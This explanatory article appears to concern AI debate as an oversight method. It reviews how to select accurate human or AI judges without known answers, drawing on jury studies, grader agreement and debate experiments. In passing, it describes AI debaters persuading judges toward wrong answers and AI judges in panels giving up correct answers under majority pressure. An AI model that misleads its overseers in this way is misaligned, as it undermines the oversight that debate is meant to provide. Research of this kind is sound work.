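Some professions have no answer key even for a test. Nobody can look up the right grade for an essay or the right sentence for a burglar. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is a way to score people in such fields without one. It assumes that a good judge responds differently to different cases, which is called discrimination, and responds in the same way when the same case comes up again. The index is a ratio:

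variation between different cases / variation between repeated judgements of the same case.

Suppose a judge reads three debates twice, a few months apart, and each time states the probability that Red is right. The judge says 85% and then 75% for the first debate, 55% and 45% for the second, and 25% and 15% for the third. The standard formulas give 1,800 for the variation between debates and 50 for the variation between repeated answers to the same debate, so the index is 1,800/50, or 36. Another judge has the same average for each debate, but the two answers differ by 40 points instead of 10, so the index is 1,800/800, or 2.25. The ratio also prevents judges from scoring well by giving the same answer for every debate.

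The index does moderately well on tasks with known answers. In one test, twelve golfers putted a ball towards targets at different distances. The index used only how far the balls rolled, yet its ranking of the golfers correlated at 0.68 with their accuracy. A score for closeness to the group's average did better, at 0.89. For twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the index's correlation was 0.46.

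A judge can be consistently wrong and still score highly on the index. If the first judge in the example had reversed every probability, saying 15% and 25% for the first debate and so on, the index would still be 36. A judge who reliably favours the longer speech could also get a high score. This is a particular problem with AI judges because some, like the Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested, make nearly the same errors every time. People may forget their earlier judgements, but a memorable debate could make them look more consistent than they are. The index can help to exclude erratic experts, but a high score doesn't show that an expert is right.

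### What a 10% expert error rate does to a lay judge's score

Suppose an expert decides 100 debates and gets 10 wrong, while a lay judge gets 20 wrong. The lay judge's true accuracy is 80%, but developers see only how often the two verdicts match. If the expert and the lay judge never make a mistake on the same debate, they disagree on 30 debates and match on 70. Each mistake they share adds two matches, because one of the expert's errors and one of the lay judge's errors no longer cause disagreements.

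| Debates that both get wrong | Lay judge's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 2 (expected if mistakes are independent) | 74% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

A judge who is always right would also score 90%, so the filter couldn't distinguish this judge from one who makes 20 mistakes, including all of the expert's.

An expert's mistakes do much less damage when they are independent of the judges' mistakes, because they narrow the gaps between judges' expected scores but keep the judges in the right order. Developers who knew the expert's error rate could recover the true scores with the correction used in peer prediction, but they would also need to know how many mistakes the judge and expert share. Experts may avoid many lay errors because they know more, but they read the same transcript as the judges and could fall for the same persuasive argument.

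### Judges and juries

Criminal trials are the closest existing example of experts and lay people hearing the same adversarial argument. The prosecution and defence argue before a professional judge and a lay jury, and usually nobody can establish afterwards who was right. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected data on 3,576 American jury trials, asking judges how they would have decided each case. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001. Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

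| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

A third study, by Heuer and Penrod, found 74% agreement, according to the encyclopedia article *Jury*. In the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, the rate varied much more between places, from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, though the courts may have tried different kinds of cases.

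Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) left out undecided juries, which raised the agreement rates to 80% and 77%. If judges and juries had convicted at their actual rates but chosen the defendants at random, they would still have agreed 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for the older trials and 0.38 for the newer ones.

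Spencer used the agreement rates to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that the judge is. In the simplest version, judge and jury are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently, so the formula for two judges' agreement rate becomes s = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

The newer trials' unrounded agreement rate of 76.9% gives an accuracy of 87%, and the older trials give 89%. At these rates, about one jury verdict in every eight or nine was wrong.

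The equation has a second solution, in which judges and juries are both usually wrong, and Spencer rules it out by assumption. He expects the remaining errors to make the estimates too high. Judges are probably somewhat more accurate than juries, and if they were 10 points more accurate, the juries in the newer trials would be right only 82% of the time. Judges and juries also see the same evidence and face the same community pressures, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If those shared mistakes raised agreement by 6.5 points, the estimate would again be 82%, and if they raised it by 13.7 points, 76%. The estimates would be too low only if juries were more accurate than judges, or if mistakes by one made mistakes by the other less likely.

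A verdict may be right because it matches what the defendant did, or because it applies the law correctly to the evidence in court. Spencer's simple estimate works for either meaning of "right". Experts judging a debate face the same ambiguity when they must choose between what they know and what the transcript supports.

Spencer also fitted more detailed models to the newer trials, using judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. The table gives the results of the two models he considered usable.

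| Estimate | Judges | Juries |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 87–88% | 83–85% |
| Convict a defendant who is not guilty | 37–39% | 20–25% |
| Acquit a defendant who is guilty | 2–3% | 13–14% |

The estimates are uncertain, partly because there were only 290 trials and few of the defendants were innocent. The models also leave out strong but misleading evidence, which could fool the judge and jury in the same trial. Still, the estimates illustrate how a slightly more accurate expert can be a biased standard. If a court kept only the jurors who agreed with the judge, then in more than a third of the trials with an innocent defendant, it would keep those who voted to convict.

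Much of the disagreement between trial judges and juries seems to come from different thresholds for conviction. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. A debate judge needs a similar threshold when one side proposes an answer and the other attacks it, because the judge has to decide how serious an objection must be to reject the answer. If the experts used as the standard are stricter or more lenient than most people, the lay judges selected for agreeing with them would tend to be too.

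Lay people can also disagree with experts about values. According to *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed only 34% of disagreements between judges and juries to facts alone, with 21% due to values alone and 45% to a mixture of both. They also suggested that close evidence "liberates" juries to act on values outside the law, as Farrell and Givelber (2010) describe in *Liberation Reconsidered*. A juror may therefore follow every argument and still reach a different verdict from the judge.

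Comparing lay people's answers with each other may sometimes be enough to find the correct answer to a purely legal question. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) used the answers of 1,318 adults to work out the correct verdicts in five short written cases. These verdicts consistently agreed with the judge's instructions on the law, although five cases are a small test.

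### Expert graders in AI development

AI developers have used a version of the expert filter for years. OpenAI tested contractors before letting them label data for InstructGPT, one of its early models trained on people's ratings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers compared candidates' labels with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive content and ranking the model's answers. They aimed for at least 75% agreement on each, but made the final selection subjectively. If the researchers were right 90% of the time on a two-way choice and mistakes were independent, a candidate who agreed with them 75% of the time would be right about 81% of the time.

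*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, lists agreement with other labellers and agreement with experts as the two standard ways to screen labellers. It also describes a project that started with "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts and gradually added more. If existing members set the standard for new ones, the new members could inherit the first group's errors.

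More recent evaluations often recruit specialists as graders. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

If one piece of work in each comparison were truly better and the graders made mistakes independently, then by Spencer's formula the experts would be right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%. The 5-point difference in agreement would then correspond to a difference of nearly 8 points in accuracy. However, some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, because two reports can be good in different ways.

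How much experts agree depends on what they are judging. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), three pathologists graded prostate cancers. Each one's average agreement with the other two was between 0.57 and 0.67 for one set of samples and between 0.90 and 0.94 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers could restrict the filter to debates on which experts agree, but this would remove many of the hard debates, where good judges are most useful.

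In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts agreed no better than chance when rating the overall quality of AI-written analyses of lung cancer data. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, while the scores of the two kinds of AI system they were comparing differed by only 0.39. The sample was small, but a lay judge's agreement with either expert would have been little evidence that the judge was reliable.

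Replacing the experts with AI models can make the standard look more reliable than it is. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. When two scientists judged whether a comment was significant, their agreement score was 0.44. Three AI models scored 0.83 to 0.88 with each other but only 0.43 to 0.55 with the scientists. The models appear to share a standard that differs from the scientists', so a lay judge who agreed with one model would probably agree with the others without being any closer to the scientists.

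Training graders together can increase their agreement. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), two graders with English degrees practised applying the marking guide in two-hour sessions before grading people's interpretations of poems. They agreed 85.4% of the time on whether readers had correctly identified a poem's features. Some of this agreement presumably came from learning the same rules, and if a rule is bad, graders who both follow it will agree on the wrong mark.

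*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI systems in companies, uses expert verdicts to correct an AI judge. The AI judge scores every output, and experts grade a small random sample. If the AI judge passes 80% of all outputs, but its pass rate on the sample is 10 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected pass rate is 70%. This is much cheaper than having experts grade everything, but it corrects only the average. Debate training rewards each debater for an individual verdict, so it would still require a way to identify which verdicts were wrong.

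The protocol also requires a minimum level of agreement among the experts. At least two practitioners grade each task, a third settles disagreements, and a measure counts towards a decision only if Cohen's kappa is at least 0.6. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% agreement. The judges and juries in both trial studies would miss this minimum, and so would the *GDPval* experts, whose 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. When graders miss the minimum, *EnterpriseVal* calls for revising the marking guide. A developer whose experts disagreed this often about debates could rewrite the questions or the judging instructions before using the experts to select other judges.

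## Debate experiments: how much judges differ, and what marks the better ones

Radiologists, forecasters and juries are only stand-ins for debate judges, but a few experiments have had people or AI models judge actual debates, or something close to them, on questions with known answers. None of the experiments described here tested any of the three filters, which would mean scoring judges against a majority, slower judges or experts and then checking whether the high scorers were more accurate. The results do give some idea of how much judges differ, and of whether a developer could recognise the better ones without an answer key.

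### Able judges who still failed

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI ran debates between people, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the team first planned to show transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Good data was hard to get, even with screening for ability, because the workers tried to finish as fast as possible. The team then switched to stronger judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

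Barnes and colleagues dropped their planned statistical comparisons early on, so they report observations rather than measurements. They blamed the problems they saw mostly on the debate format, which let a dishonest debater ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. They therefore changed the rules, for example by letting a debater question separate copies of the opponent that couldn't coordinate their answers. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

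A filter can't help if nobody in the pool can judge the debates, and a slow judge who fails after an hour is no use as a reference. But the team deliberately chose hard puzzles that attentive people often get wrong, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The trouble with the crowd workers is a better argument for filters. Screening measured how well people could work but not whether they would make the effort, so a score based on their actual verdicts might have caught carelessness that the screening missed.

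### Skill or luck in the New York University debates

Judges did better in the debates about science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues ran. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people. The best two judged a total of 36 debates and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

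Such records could be luck. If every judge were right 84% of the time, two particular judges would get 36 out of 36 between them with probability 0.84³⁶, or about 0.2%. But nobody named this pair in advance, and 19 people form 171 pairs. If every pair had judged 36 debates between them, the expected number of perfect pairs would be about 0.3, so finding one is not very surprising.

That calculation overstates the chance of getting these records by luck, because few pairs of judges can have judged so many debates. The average was about eight per person. If the top two judged 18 each, at most eight people could have judged that many, and the chance that two or more of them would have perfect records by luck is about 4%. This is weak evidence of skill. The top half's results add little, because a judge who is right 84% of the time has a 59% chance of a perfect record over three debates.

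Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates differences in judges' skill from chance, using all their sessions, including consultancies and debates between copies of GPT-4. The model's estimates are in log-odds, where a 50% chance of being right is 0 and an 86% chance is 1.8, and the table converts them into percentages. The table's weaker and stronger judges are one standard deviation below and above the typical judge, so about two thirds of judges would fall between them.

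| Who argues to the judge | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| One person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Two AI debaters | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| One AI adviser | 52% | 86% | 97% |

These estimates are rough, since most judges took part in only a few sessions of each kind. Taken at face value, they suggest that filtering judges would help less in debates between people than in debates between AI systems. If a score correlated with accuracy at 0.56, as agreement did for radiologists, keeping the top-scoring quarter of judges would raise accuracy by about 4 points in the human debates and 11 in the AI ones.

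The wider range among judges in debates between AIs is encouraging, because developers would use AI debaters. But part of the judges' skill may have been in getting useful answers out of a weak model. In debates, about a third of GPT-4's quotations from the story repeated earlier ones. In feedback sessions, judges shared tips such as asking the model about the opposite answer, because its reply often showed which side it was on. That skill would help less against a stronger debater.

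The judges also learned the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so some of the differences between them may reflect practice. Judges wouldn't get this feedback on questions that nobody can answer. A pool of ordinary workers would also probably vary more than one made up largely of competitive debaters.

### Signs of a hasty verdict

A developer can see how a judge behaves without knowing who is right. Michael and colleagues found that 25% of wrong verdicts came after a single round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing their preferred answer. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to reply.

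These percentages come from about 24 wrong verdicts, so they represent roughly six debates and two debates, respectively. They also don't show how often judges did the same thing in the roughly 130 debates they judged correctly. If 10% of those correct verdicts also came after a single round, then one-round verdicts were right only 68% of the time, and stopping early was a useful sign of error. If 25% did, stopping early didn't predict errors. If 40% did, one-round verdicts were right 90% of the time and were more accurate than the rest.

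A judge who often stops debates early may be lazy, overconfident or quick to spot the answer, and a filter based on this habit would reject all three kinds of judge. The third explanation is plausible because judges should stop early when a debate is easy, and the scoring rule encouraged this by penalizing extra rounds. Michael and colleagues had set the penalty low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round if it raised that confidence by only 2 percentage points. They suspect that judges still stopped too soon because another round took time and effort.

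Michael and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy of requiring another round after the first one and whenever the judge changes their mind. This would prevent hasty verdicts by any judge, and it needs no score.

The quality of a judge's reasoning might be a better sign of reliability than its speed. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked both debaters to rate how sound the judge's reasoning was. Everyone had already seen the right answer, which probably influenced the ratings. Developers could collect ratings before revealing the answer, but a debater who had just won would still have a reason to rate the judge highly.

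### What judges believed beforehand

Two experiments measured what judges thought about the subject before the debate. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people recruited online about scientific developments that most of them knew little about, such as quantum computers or mirror-image molecules. The judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist. They then chose between two more specific claims and stated their confidence. Finally, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

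Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people about it and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged 448 debates between copies of GPT-4o about specific factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The table gives each group's accuracy before and after a debate.

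| Experiment | Judges' starting belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | True | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Carro and colleagues | False | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |

In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who started with a false belief improved more than the others but still finished 26 points behind them. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the two groups finished almost level, although the margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction.

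The contrast probably comes from the questions. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that the false general belief supported the false specific claim. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will doubt that the United States restricted a market for them. Scepticism about COVID-19 doesn't bear as directly on whether one kind of mask filters better than another. Even before the debates, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others.

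If a filter scored judges on debates like Carro and colleagues', it would partly select people who happened to start with the right belief, which may predict little about how well they would judge a debate on another subject. Judges may also learn from one debate to the next on the same subject. When Carro and colleagues followed a debate with a different question on the same topic, judges answered it with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The result was not clearly above chance, but a developer would still do well to draw each judge's test debates from many topics.

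Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results also suggest that the people who judge better under one procedure may not do so under another. With a single adviser, sceptics finished at 64.3% and people with mainstream views at 56%, but the evidence that the procedure changed the gap between the groups was weak.

### How far to trust a confident judge

Confidence is the most studied sign of reliability that needs no answer key, and its usefulness varied between experiments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, and those with at least 85 were right about 75% of the time. The verdicts below 85, nearly three quarters of the total, were right about 56% of the time. Confidence therefore separated fairly good verdicts from ones little better than guesses, but it didn't identify a group that was almost always right.

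The New York University judges' accuracy rose much less with confidence. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only 4 points above their overall accuracy. Rahman and colleagues' judges were also overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. After debates, their Brier score (lower is better, calculated without the factor of two) was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. After consultancies it was 0.335, worse than saying 50% every time.

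Confidence before the debate is even less useful. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who began with low confidence reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for those with moderate confidence and 70.7% for those with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people improved about 4 points more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who wants to use confidence would do better to ask for it after the debate.

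Human verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment were most accurate when votes were weighted by confidence, but weighting barely improved on a plain majority. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but hadn't voted together. A plain majority was right in 45 groups and a weighted vote in 47. Weighting had the same two-group advantage before anyone read a debate. This difference is too small to show that confident people deserve more weight. The comparison also uses only one verdict per person, so it can't show whether some people's confidence is consistently more informative than others'.

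### When judges talk to each other

Carro and colleagues also had 127 people discuss their verdicts in small groups for three to ten minutes. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), so confidence measured after discussion would have been a worse guide to who was right.

Discussion can raise the agreement score of a panel of AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The judges gave verdicts, exchanged arguments and then gave verdicts again. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and those in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%.

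When consensus was not required, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one in 18%. The correct judges switched more often even though they were more confident. In panels of seven, the rates were 17% and 9%. A correct judge who gives in to a mistaken majority becomes wrong but gets a higher agreement score, so a filter should use the verdicts that judges give before any discussion.

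In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, 11% of minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer, while 28% of those with the false belief adopted it. Discussion raised accuracy in these panels from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical judges. The experiment changed the models and personas together, so it's unclear which of the two helped. A filter that repeatedly selects judges who agree could produce the kind of uniform panel in which a correct minority gives in to the majority.

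### Why debate helped people more than AI models

Debate improved people's verdicts, but its effect on AI judges depended on the model. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were both right about 85% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time and GPT-5.2 90%. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. A ranking based on accuracy before the debate would have placed the first two models level, even though they were more than 11 points apart afterwards.

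Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the human judges knew little about the topics, so they had much to learn from the debaters. The AI judges had probably met the facts in training, so they had less to learn and could be misled by a persuasive false argument. When an AI judge started out wrong, it was usually because the researchers had told it to hold a false belief. They had also told it to answer authentically from that point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer authentically.

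The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to learn much from them, and the small models too weak to assess their arguments. People presumably had the widest gap, at least in knowledge, and still benefited, so ability alone can't explain the results. Carro and colleagues call the ability-gap explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap deliberately. They also mention that models trained mainly to answer questions directly may be unfamiliar with judging debates. A developer choosing AI judges would therefore need to test them on debates with the debaters they will face.

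### Judges who know what the AI thinks

A judge may know, or be able to guess, which answer an AI system favours. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people's judgement in two experiments that were not full debates. The questions concerned law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

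In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a language model. Half of them first read an argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, perhaps because they were more willing to doubt it. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found this difference, so the result needs to be replicated.

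Recchia and colleagues also gave these people four reasoning tests, which a developer could use to screen judges. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with a numeracy test and 0.15 with a logical deduction test, and showed no clear relationship with the other two. These correlations are about as weak as the link between intelligence tests and forecasting. However, four questions give only a very crude measure of a person's accuracy, and that alone would make any correlation look smaller than it is.

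The second experiment measured accuracy better. Freelancers answered 48 questions each, reading the AI's answer to each question and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. The 106 people in the main groups averaged 73% to 74%, with a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, which is about what chance would produce if everyone were equally skilled. Ten more people did the same research without seeing an AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

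Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense. Anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would score exactly 75%, so deference makes the scores of good and bad judges more alike. It would also make judges agree with each other more, so a score based on agreement would favour the most deferential. Developers who want to find the best judges should avoid telling them which side the AI would take if asked directly.

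People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each right answer didn't prevent this. They may have treated every fact that supported part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion. A judge who thinks for longer but knows the AI's answer could make the same mistake, and the reference verdict would then be confident but wrong.

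### An accidental test of agreement

Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing a filter, though they didn't set out to. They had AI judges decide the same claims as their human judges, using the same debate procedure, and recorded how often the verdicts matched. Both AI judges were GPT-4o, one with no special instructions and the other with a persona copied from one of the human participants, including that person's age, politics and views on COVID-19.

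| AI judge | Accuracy | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| With persona | 77–79% | 66.1% |

A filter that used the human verdicts as its reference would have ranked the less accurate judge slightly higher. The 1.8-point difference in agreement is small enough to be chance. The human judges were right just 70% of the time, so even if people and models made their mistakes independently, the formula for two judges predicts that the better judge would lead by only about 3 points in agreement. With 448 debates, an advantage of about 8 points in accuracy could easily fail to show up in the agreement score.

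## Selection in practice: how filters can bias the choice of judges

A filter that fails to separate accurate judges from inaccurate ones may still select people who share a political leaning, a way of life or a profession. Debaters will then learn to persuade that kind of person. Nobody appears to have measured this selection bias in AI debate. The closest evidence comes from American murder trials, online surveys and data labelling for AI training.

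### A majority and a minority who are equally accurate

Suppose 100 judges read debates on contested questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Eighty of them say yes 70% of the time, and the other 20 say yes 30% of the time. A judge picked at random therefore says yes with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If judges decide independently, a member of the majority agrees with a random judge with probability

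0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 54.8%,

and a member of the minority with probability

0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.38 = 45.2%.

Neither group is more accurate. If the questions had right answers, and the right answer were yes for half of them, judges in both groups would be right 50% of the time.

Now suppose a developer scores everyone on 100 such questions, comparing each verdict with that of one random judge, and keeps the top half.

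| Group | Judges in the pool | Expected agreement | Judges kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 54.8% | 49 |
| Minority | 20 | 45.2% | 1 |

Comparing each verdict with everyone else's makes the scores more precise, which makes the result worse because the filter would then almost certainly remove all 20 minority judges. The share of yes verdicts rises from 62% to about 69%, so a debater arguing for no wins less often, although no judge has improved. A judge who always voted yes without reading anything would agree with a random judge 62% of the time and score higher than both groups.

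Real pools may be less divided than this. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in everyday situations, and raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. But most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about particular cases.

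### What each reference verdict favours

A filter that selects judges by their agreement with the majority favours majority opinion. An ordinary majority vote does too, but people in the minority still get to vote, and they win whenever enough others join them. The filter removes them from every later debate, including those they would have won. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns of a similar risk with its model, which predicts each labeller's answers separately. The model preserves minority views, but developers could also use it to identify labellers who often disagree with the majority and give them less weight, which could marginalise them more than majority voting does.

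Slow judges tend to be people with time to spare. Someone who agrees to spend an hour on each of 50 debates is more likely to be retired, a student or between jobs than to be a parent working two shifts. If such people lean a particular way on questions about pensions or working hours, the filter will select quick judges who lean the same way. A developer could reduce the problem by drawing the slow judges at random from the whole pool and paying them enough to accept, though some would still refuse or drop out.

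Experts bring the outlook of their profession. Trial judges, for example, are more willing than juries to convict on middling evidence. Experts can also differ from lay people because of their commitments. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) cites a study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists, serving as the experts, systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. The activists may have noticed things that other people missed, or they may have drawn the line in a different place. A filter that used their verdicts as its reference would favor judges who notice the same things and judges who draw the line in the same place.

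### Juries without opponents of the death penalty

American courts have long used a filter with a similar side effect. In trials where the defendant could be sentenced to death, the same jury traditionally decides both guilt and punishment, so courts exclude people who would never vote for execution. This practice, called death qualification, is meant for the punishment decision, but it also changes who decides guilt.

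Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested the effect on 288 Californians eligible for jury service. Of these, 258 would consider voting for the death penalty and 30 never would. The researchers had already excluded anyone who said the possible sentence would stop them from judging guilt fairly. Everyone watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of the real trial of a man who had stabbed another outside a bar and pleaded self-defence or accident.

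| | Death-qualified jurors | Excludable jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Voted guilty of some offence | 77.9% | 53.3% |
| Voted guilty after an hour's discussion | 86.3% | 65.5% |
| Questions about the evidence answered correctly, out of 14 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Probability of guilt needed to convict | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Believability of the police eyewitness, from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

The two groups remembered the evidence about equally well and said they needed about the same degree of certainty, but they disagreed about whom to believe. Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), in *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, report that differences in how people interpret evidence and in their threshold for conviction may both play a part. Asking people directly about probability is a crude way to measure that threshold.

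An agreement filter would make the same kind of exclusion without anyone asking about the death penalty. If these first votes were typical of many trials and jurors voted independently, two death-qualified jurors would agree 66% of the time, while an excludable juror and a death-qualified juror would agree only 52% of the time. The filter would reject most of the excludable jurors, who remembered the evidence at least as well as the death-qualified jurors did.

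The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 30 excludable jurors and one trial, but there is little doubt about its direction. Cowan and colleagues review five earlier studies that found the same tendency, though it was not always statistically significant. The studies' methods ranged from written cases to a national poll of 2,068 adults. In one, Hans Zeisel collected 464 first votes from people who had served on real juries in Chicago and New York. He grouped the votes by how the whole jury had split, to allow roughly for the strength of the evidence. Jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often in 10 of the 11 groups. The filter makes convictions more likely whether or not the defendant is guilty, but these studies don't show that death-qualified jurors are less accurate, because nobody knows which verdicts were right.

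Death qualification also changes the jury's racial make-up. According to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification*, Fitzgerald and Ellsworth found that it excluded about 25% of Black people and 15% of white people. The page also describes the researcher Craig Haney's argument that the questioning itself biases jurors, because discussing the punishment before the trial suggests that the defendant is probably guilty. Screening could bias debate judges too, because candidates who learn that their score depends on agreement have a reason to guess what other people will say instead of deciding who is right.

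### Predicting a juror's verdict from a questionnaire

Lawyers also try to select jurors who will favour their side, and some hire consultants to help. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) compared how well three professional consultants and two simple algorithms could predict mock jurors' verdicts from questionnaires alone. The 410 mock jurors, recruited online, answered questions about their background and attitudes and then decided a wrongful dismissal case. For the 137 jurors set aside for testing, the consultants' majority prediction was correct 69.3% of the time, and the better algorithm, a random forest, was correct 81.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been correct about 57% of the time.

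The algorithm's accuracy measures how well it predicts which way jurors lean, not how well it identifies good judges. A developer who used such a tool to choose judges could therefore fill a pool with people who favour one answer before they have read the debate. A personality or open-mindedness test carries the same risk if its questions also pick up political attitudes.

Leaving out race and gender doesn't solve this. The random forest was right 81.8% of the time with or without them, because nearly all of the useful information came from jurors' attitudes. One of the strongest predictors was whether people thought diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups. If these opinions differ by race, a filter based on attitudes could exclude more people of one race without using race as an input. Murthy and colleagues did not check how their algorithms treated different groups, and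 call for such checks before anyone uses the algorithms in court.

The consultants also show the danger of treating agreement within a profession as evidence of accuracy. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.76, which means they agreed on roughly 88% of jurors. If their mistakes had been independent, that much agreement would imply that each was right about 94% of the time. But their majority was right 69% of the time, so they presumably shared many mistaken ideas about what kind of person sides with an employer.

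### Attention checks

Survey researchers often discard answers from people who fail an attention check, such as a question that tells them which option to pick. Developers would probably want a similar check for debate judges, to exclude those who don't read the debate. But Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with people's age, gender, education, survey experience and the device they used. They conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, and recommend shorter questions that more people will read properly.

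The bias may be small. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* tested another kind of check, which asks people about a short practice passage before the real experiment. It found that passing was consistently linked only to age and race, not to politics, and both links were modest. But a debate transcript is much longer than a survey question, so a check on whether judges have read one might exclude more people who read slowly or work in a second language.

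### Removing labellers who disagree

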